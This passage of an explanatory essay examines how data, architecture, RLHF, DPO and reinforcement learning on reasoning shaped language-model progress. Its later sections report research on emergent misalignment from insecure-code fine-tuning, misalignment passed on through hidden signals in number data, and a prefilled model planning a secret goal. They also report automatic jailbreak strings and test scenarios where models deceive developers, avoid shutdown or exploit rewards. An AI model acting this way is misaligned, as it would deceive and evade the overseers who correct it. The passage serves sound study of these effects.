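Newer data did not always help. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han explain that OLMES mostly tests the kind of English found on web pages, and that much of the Pile's material may therefore have helped little. This fits Millidge's definition of better data, and a programming benchmark might have ranked the datasets differently.

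The model multiplier is also less certain than its error bars indicate, because Patel and Han could not tune every setting for every recipe. OLMo 2 came with recommended learning rates for small models, while the learning rates for the older recipes came from a formula fitted to a limited set of trials. This may have favoured OLMo 2, the newest recipe.

### Why the gains do not multiply

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations and fitted the scores with

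score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect

This accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The remaining 12 per cent comes from noise and any interaction between recipe and corpus. These two sources are hard to separate because each combination was run only once.

But if the compute savings were independent, the six-year multipliers would give a joint gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only 15 over six years, and even the upper end of its error range, 1.65 times a year, compounds to 20.

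The score gains from two improvements can add even when their compute savings do not multiply. Suppose a baseline model scores 40 and, at every compute budget, a new corpus adds 6 points, a new recipe adds 3, and the two together add 9. To find each compute saving, we cut the improved model's compute until its score falls back to 40. Suppose the first tenfold cut lowers the score by 6 points and the second by 9, because cuts lower scores more when compute is already low. The corpus then gives a tenfold saving and the recipe a 3.2-fold saving, which would multiply to 32. With both improvements, the first tenfold cut removes 6 of the 9 added points. The other 3 allow a third of the second tenfold cut on a logarithmic scale, a further factor of 2.2, so the joint saving is about 22-fold.

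This probably isn't the whole explanation for Patel and Han's result. For this to lower the joint gain from 44 to 15, the score would have to fall about six times as steeply beyond the first twelvefold cut as before it. The additive fit also describes all 49 combinations only on average, so it could miss an interaction between the newest recipe and the newest corpus. The grid also used a smaller budget than the one behind the headline multipliers.

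Because of this discrepancy, the experiment supports a large role for data but not a precise split between data and recipe. Suppose that both separate multipliers are measured from the 2019 recipe and corpus, and ignore any change with scale. If we count the corpus first, it gets a factor of 12.0 and leaves 1.25 for the recipe. If we count the recipe first, it gets 3.7 and leaves 4.1 for the corpus. Data's share on a logarithmic scale is therefore between 52 and 92 per cent.

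The gains from separate changes to the model also do not multiply together. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from each of several changes that turned an older recurrent network into a modern transformer. The estimates multiplied to 21.7, but the complete change gave only 7.9. Removing one modern component from a network can do more damage than that component's share of the overall progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts were not designed for that engine.

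### Gains that small runs can miss

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations. By the earlier estimate, pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took up to 3.4 million times as many. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making such large runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, and memory can run out. A change that prevents these failures may save no compute in a small run, but at a large enough scale the old method may never match the new method's performance with any finite amount of compute, which leaves the multiplier undefined.

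Millidge's later essay also gives more weight to model design than Betker, who claims that only the dataset matters. A very wide two-layer network can represent almost any function in theory, but Millidge considers it useless in practice for language. He lists five conditions for successful scaling: a suitable dataset, an objective, a trainable and sufficiently expressive architecture, a stable optimizer, and the infrastructure to run it all. On this view, data can explain much of the progress made once the other four conditions are met.

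Carefully selected data may help less in larger training runs. Poor text takes up a smaller share of a large model's capacity, so the model can absorb more of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the claim that filtering helps when the compute budget is small but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

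However, a gain about as large as Patel and Han's seems possible with 10 to 1,000 times their largest budget. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that used between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations and claimed a tenfold saving in computation for its new web dataset. Most choices between datasets matter less, since most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

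Patel and Han also left out the kinds of data that Millidge considers most important. Their datasets were mostly different selections from the same web crawl, without the synthetic examples and work commissioned from experts that AI companies now use. On the model side, they excluded better tokenizers, and their measure did not count efficiency gains in running a finished model.

### Design changes that pay off at scale

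The 2019 starting point excludes the largest change in architecture, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues did compare transformers with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before 2017. They trained all the networks on C4, a single corpus of web text, so this experiment could not measure any gain from better data.

Most of the separate changes they tested in a small transformer saved less than a factor of two. Replacing the basic optimizer with AdamW gave 1.67, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The move from the LSTM to the transformer was different, because its advantage grew with computation. They fitted each network's best losses with

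L − 1.9 = A / C^α

This is a simpler version of Merrill and colleagues' formula, with the floor E fixed at 1.9 and computation C in place of parameters and tokens.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

If we set the losses of the LSTM and the modern transformer equal and solve for the two budgets, the multiplier is proportional to

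C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 1.9 times as large. In the experiments, the advantage rose from a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to a factor of 29 at a loss of 4.4. The early and modern transformers had nearly the same exponent, and the newer components together gave a multiplier of only 1.33.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move from the LSTM to the transformer accounted for a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and training tokens, which developers adopted after 2022, gave another factor of 3.7. This change is hard to classify as either data or model design because it means training a smaller network on more text. The remaining changes brought the combined factor to about 3,360. The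 first two changes, both scale-dependent, made up 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

That total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 derived from Ho and colleagues' estimate. Gundlach and colleagues mention data selection and better tokenizers as possible reasons for the gap, but the uncertainty of their extrapolation could also explain it. The largest LSTM had only 20.5 million parameters, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's scaling. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

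The remaining factors may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token. Forethought cites two studies that estimated gains of 7 and 20 and found that the gains grew with computation.

These results are compatible with Patel and Han's. Replacing recurrent networks with transformers could have saved a great deal of computation, and better data could still have contributed more than changes to the transformer after 2019. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM. When compared with an ordinary transformer, they show no growth in efficiency, under the paper's assumption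 of a constant gain.

The fits partly support Betker's view. Gundlach and colleagues found that a loss floor of about 1.9 fit the LSTM as well as the transformers. If that is right, all three models would predict the corpus equally well after unlimited training. But with a 352-fold difference in compute, a developer who had only LSTMs would not reach that level in practice.

### An ability that needed both

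In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. For example, if a prompt gives invented names for three unfamiliar symbols and then shows one of the symbols again, a model with this ability can supply the right name even though the name never appeared in training.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues studied where this ability comes from by training small networks on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. They varied how many different characters there were and how they were distributed. In some training sets, the same character tended to appear several times within a sequence, much as a person's name recurs within a news article but is rare elsewhere. They tested the networks on characters that had not appeared in training.

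Transformers learned to use the examples in the sequence when characters appeared in clusters and many characters were rare. With evenly spread data, they tended to memorize the labels in their weights, which did not help with new characters. Recurrent networks did not develop this in-context learning even when they trained on the same clustered data.

In these experiments, replacing only the recurrent network or only the evenly spread data achieved nothing, and the whole gain came from replacing both. An additive formula like the one Patel and Han fitted would describe this result badly.

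Chan and colleagues' result shows that the same dataset can produce an ability in one network but not in another under comparable training. It doesn't show that every network without attention lacks the ability, because the recurrent networks they tested were older designs. Betker could also reply that those networks needed more weights or more training, and a finite experiment can't rule that out.

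### The same data with different starting weights

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a dataset's effect can also depend on the weights a model has before training on it. They gave a "teacher" language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed any sequences that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. If the student started from the same base model as the teacher, it also came to prefer owls, an effect they called subliminal learning. The effect generally disappeared when the student was built on a different base model.

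A simplified calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how the network's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

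δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs on those inputs, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher's, its outputs respond differently to changes in those weights, and the calculation no longer guarantees that it moves in the teacher's direction.

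Different base models have usually had different pretraining data, so the students did not really share a dataset. Cloud and colleagues' experiment with small image classifiers avoids this problem. They trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained students to imitate only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. A student that started from the same random weights as the teacher learned to recognize digits, but a student that started from different random weights did not, even though both had the same architecture, objective and training data.

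The noise images did not specify how to classify a digit, so the starting weights could have a large effect on the result. They could have had much less effect if the dataset had covered the digits themselves.

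## How training on human preferences changed the objective and the model

RLHF adjusts the weights of a trained model to make answers that people prefer more likely. The architecture stays almost the same, so RLHF is a good test of how much a new objective and new data can change a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

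### From example answers to a reward

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. This step changed only the data.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second transformer whose last layer outputs one number for a whole answer instead of a score for every token. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is taken to be

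P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The loss for each pair is the negative log of the probability the formula gives to the contractor's choice. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

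A reward model can't be much more consistent than the people it learns from. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of pairs of responses. Reward models trained on some contractors' rankings correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of other contractors' choices.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes an answer to a new prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step and needed no human labels for them, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors.

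### The KL penalty

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model that maximizes its score may find strange answers that it overrates. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

J = average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that appeared in the next-token loss.

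Suppose the reference model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the objective comes out as follows.

| Probability of the second answer | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A model that always gives the better answer does no better on this objective than one that has not changed at all. The best compromise is in between, and a general formula gives it:

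π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is an answer and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.8 and the second gets 0.2 × e², or 1.48. The second answer's share is therefore 1.48/2.28, or 0.65. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the second answer's probability rises above 0.999. An answer to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

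To see why the formula is right, solve it for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. This gives

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so J is highest at π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) presents this proof, which comes from earlier work.

### Does RLHF replace prediction or reweight it?

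The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that this is the right way to understand RLHF. Maximizing reward alone would ruin the model, they argue, because the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, training moves the model towards a target distribution instead, and they conclude that this is why RLHF succeeds. They also point to generative distributional control, a method that approaches such a target without maximizing a reward and gets comparable results.

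Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, supports them. It puts the expression for r(y) into the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z cancels because only the difference between two rewards matters. The loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l is then

−log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). A developer can minimize this directly on the pairs, without a reward model and without having the model write new answers during training. In theory it has the same optimum as RLHF.

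RLHF can reweight a predictor drastically. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every possible answer has some probability. If an answer starts at 10⁻²⁰ and its reward is 4.6 higher than that of every other answer, then with β at 0.1 its probability at the optimum is about 49 per cent. In practice, training can only reward answers that the model actually writes, and it would write this one about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Training is therefore limited more by which answers the model already writes often enough to be sampled than by the formula.

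Reweighting whole answers also changes what each next-token probability depends on. Suppose 90 per cent of the reference model's answers to some prompt begin with "Sure" and the other 10 per cent begin with "First". A tenth of the "Sure" answers and nine tenths of the "First" answers receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. With β at 0.5, the average multiplier is 1.64 for "Sure" answers and 6.75 for "First" answers, so the probability of "First" rises from 0.10 to 0.31. Under next-token training, that probability would estimate how often "First" comes next in text. After RLHF, it also depends on the rewards that answers beginning with "First" tend to receive, which the network has to estimate before it has written them. In this sense RLHF replaces prediction, even though the new probabilities are a reweighted version of the old ones.

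The formula describes the end point of an ideal training run. The network may be unable to represent π* exactly, and developers usually stop training well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain some regularities, such as why reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence during training.

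InstructGPT doesn't fit neatly into either reading, because the last stage of its training optimized for both human preferences and next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including questions about a passage and translation from French. OpenAI greatly reduced these declines by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting text from its pretraining data.

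### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The two models had the same architecture apart from size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Part of that gap came from prompting, since the figure fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples that put it into an instruction-following mode.

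Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on the prompted GPT-3, and reinforcement learning improved the model further. These steps do not isolate the effect of the objective, because reinforcement learning also added information from the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues tested the effect of data separately by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than the model fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations, even though that model had far fewer examples, so the content of the examples mattered more than their number.

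Some of the changes went beyond style. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in other languages, although more than 96 per cent of its training prompts were in English. But the 1.3-billion-parameter version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Although this small model did not necessarily contain more knowledge, people preferred it to a model more than 100 times larger, which shows how badly the original objective suited users' requests.

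### Lost variety and miscalibration

Under the formula for π*, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had before RLHF, so RLHF need not make a model less varied. But rewards are rarely equal, and with β at 0.02, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by about 148. If the reward model gives slightly higher rewards to one opening or tone, the trained model may use it almost every time.

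Korbak and colleagues list earlier studies in which training on rewards made text more repetitive and less varied in translation, summarization, dialogue, story writing and code. Many of those studies used automatic rewards, so they are evidence about reward maximization in general. Later, in 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the variety of a model's answers compared with supervised fine-tuning.

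The objective can also damage calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose a base model can't tell apart many similar questions and gives 0.8 to answer A and 0.2 to answer B on each. A is right on 80 per cent of them and B on the rest. If raters give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With β at 0.1, the optimum puts more than 99.9 per cent on A, although A is still right only 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions and that post-training made its calibration considerably worse.

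### Is alignment superficial?

Researchers often call the training that makes a model helpful and harmless "alignment". In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a few good examples can set a model's manner of answering. Its model, LIMA, was a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers with the ordinary next-token loss and no reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the rest. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. GPT-4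 and DaVinci003 had different base models from LIMA's, so these comparisons partly reflect differences in pretraining. Alpaca 65B allowed a fairer comparison because it was the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA. That result supports the claim about manner of answering. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, which the preference study did not measure directly.

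In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts, then gave the base model the same text up to each point and ranked its choices for the next token. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals. They also got base models to behave like assistants with a prompt containing instructions and three example answers. On their own set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat some fine-tuned versions.

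High token agreement between the base and chat models is weaker evidence than it seems. Grammar and context determine many tokens almost completely, and even networks with different architectures gave highly correlated probabilities in Michaelov and colleagues' experiments. Lin and colleagues also let the chat model write the text before each token. Once an answer begins with "I cannot", the base model can easily continue the refusal, but it might never have started one. In an answer of 100 tokens, about eight would fall outside the base model's top three, and one of those could decide whether the model helps at all.

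### Measuring how much post-training adds

The word "superficial" is vague, and critics have read it in different ways. Raghavendra and Lambert argue that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a handful of examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies showed that simple methods can align a model to some degree but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial.

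Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague term with a length. Let θ be a model's weights and δ a target score on a task T. They define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of additional weights. The hypothesis is then that a base model makes the necessary program very short for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the shortest programs they can find, which gives an upper bound.

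A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Without such a program, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program that short can't contain the mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to do most of it.

Before post-training, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached its highest GSM8K scores only with about 6.2 gigabytes of additions, roughly the size of the model's own weights. After post-training, additions beyond about a kilobyte hardly improved its score. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent, so it did more than make existing performance easier to reach. However, the post-training data included training examples for GSM8K, which could explain some of both effects.

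These results favour a limited version of the hypothesis. Pretraining supplies most of what a model needs for a good score, and later training makes it accessible and adds to it. But the length of a program doesn't measure how much it changes a model's behaviour. An instruction to refuse every request takes only a few bytes but would make an assistant useless. A small amount of training could likewise have a large effect if it changes something that influences many answers.

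### Evidence for and against persona selection

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mainly selects and refines a persona that the model learned in pretraining. If so, a few examples could shape that persona and affect how the model answers thousands of unrelated questions.

One prediction is that statements about an assistant should affect how the model plays it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The next-token loss had rewarded the model only for predicting sentences about Pangolin.

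Some evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that researchers use to break a model's internal vectors into separate features. Marks and colleagues report that features found in a base model usually still work after post-training. They also cite work on GPT-4o in which a feature that was active for quotations from morally dubious characters became more active when fine-tuning made the model malicious. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse and suppressing it made the model behave better, so the feature was a cause of the behavior. Marks and colleagues warn of a bias in this evidence, because features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training created.

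Models also do things that post-training is unlikely to have taught them. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When Claude Opus 4's reasoning was prefilled with an opening about a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a common example in writing about dangerous AI.

Other behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. Some models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Researchers can also use automatic search to find strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limits of the underlying model, which fails to portray the assistant correctly, like an author who gets a fact wrong. This may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If human-like behaviour counts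 as support and everything else counts as failed portrayal, observations of finished models can't test the theory, so experiments that change the training data are more useful.

### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) expands on a result the team first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions, and with the newer GPT-4.1 the rate after fine-tuning was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues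 call this effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the user's request to ask for insecure code explicitly, for instance for a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The architecture, the objective and the assistant's answers were all the same, so the difference must come from the context that the user's request gave those answers.

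Persona selection is one possible explanation. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant deliberately writes flawed code half the time, and a conscientious one writes it by accident 0.5 per cent of the time. After one flawed answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice to 50 per cent, and after two, to 99 per cent. If the user asked for flawed code and both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, the probability stays at 1 per cent.

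Taken literally, this calculation implies that after 6,000 examples the model should be certain that the assistant is malicious, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time. It may have learned a mixture of traits, or a character who is malicious mainly when writing code. Betley and colleagues found that answers were more misaligned when the questions resembled the format of the training data, which fits the second possibility.

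*Conditional misalignment* (2026) supports it further. When researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, the models looked aligned in standard tests at every mixing ratio. But they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. The harmless examples had limited where the misalignment appeared without removing it. The pattern appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

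The effect also varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, with a rise of 13.4 percentage points on a test of alignment and 23.1 on a test of deception. But it also cites a study that found no effect of insecure code in Qwen3-32B. Across open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, those better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. Some of that correlation may arise because a model with a high initial score has further to fall.

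Earlier training seems to influence which questions get misaligned answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal vectors for a question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked with vectors from both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training a base model directly, so the effect does not require earlier training as an assistant. They advise caution about the exact rates, because the base model answered every question with code, and it was sometimes unclear whether a bad answer was misaligned or just more insecure code.

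All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so they show that a change of data alone can alter behaviour broadly, but not that a character explains every such change. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a report on subliminal learning, describes a teacher model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher could become misaligned too, even after the researchers removed sequences containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Because ordinary numbers give little evidence of a malicious author, the overlap between the starting weights of teacher and student explains this case better than a choice of persona does.

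### Does pretraining text about AI still matter after post-training?

If an assistant's character comes from pretraining, then what the pretraining text says about AI should affect how the assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected material. The models had the same architecture and objective, and only the text about AI differed.

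One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They used two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the first set only. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

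| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to those scenarios. Ordinary web text may already contain enough stories of dangerous AI that adding more makes little difference.

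All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of training on about 2 million conversations, then DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose it 9 per cent of the time. So the effect of the pretraining text persisted through substantial later training.

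The model trained on text about badly behaved AI broke this pattern, making fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train away from bad behaviour if it has learned to represent that behaviour clearly. If so, we can't judge the effect of pretraining text from the base model alone, because the text also affects how the model responds to post-training.

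The persistence may also be weaker in commercial models. The safety examples in the post-training data mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or avoiding shutdown, so post-training had little opportunity to correct the behavior the test measured. Post-training also included no reinforcement learning on reasoning or other tasks. Each version was trained only once, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a model would do in a long task with real tools.

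*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts an experiment that did involve such tasks. A model became broadly misaligned after it learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Standard alignment training made it behave safely in conversations, but it remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. Training on documents that resembled pretraining text, and were written to break the association between exploiting rewards and being bad, removed the misalignment. Tice and colleagues had less success in a related test, where pretraining on examples of AI behaving well did not protect their models against emergent misalignment.

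The timing of the documents also mattered. Tice and colleagues took a model with ordinary pretraining and added the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of base training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training without a special prompt, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen such documents throughout. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining, but average scores on standard tests of ability would fall by about 2 percentage points.

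## How reinforcement learning on reasoning traces works and what it changed

The reward model in RLHF can only estimate what people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces it with an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or running tests on its code. The model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. Training then makes successful attempts more probable. OpenAI's o1 brought this kind of training to wide attention in September 2024, but the company published few details of its method. According to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the name RLVR comes from the work on Tülu 3, an open model trained with the method in 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularized the method in 2025.

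### From a checked answer to a change in the weights

DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of attempts, and the checker gives attempt i a reward r_i, here 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

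where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Apart from a scaling for length, the first update after sampling moves the weights in the direction that lowers

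L = −(1/G) Σ_i A_i Σ_t log p(y_i,t | question, y_i,1 … y_i,t−1)

where G is the number of attempts and y_i,t is token t of attempt i. This is the next-token loss on text that the model wrote itself, with a weight in front. A positive weight makes the tokens of an attempt more probable and a negative weight makes them less probable.

Nobody marks which steps in a trace were useful, but comparing attempts gives some indication. If all eight attempts open with the same sentence, its two positive and six negative weights cancel. If the model checks its arithmetic in both correct attempts and in one wrong attempt, the weights on checking add up to about +2.9. A pointless phrase that happened to appear in the same three attempts would get the same total weight, so the method needs many questions before such accidents average out.

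The size of the advantages depends on how hard the question is for the model. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

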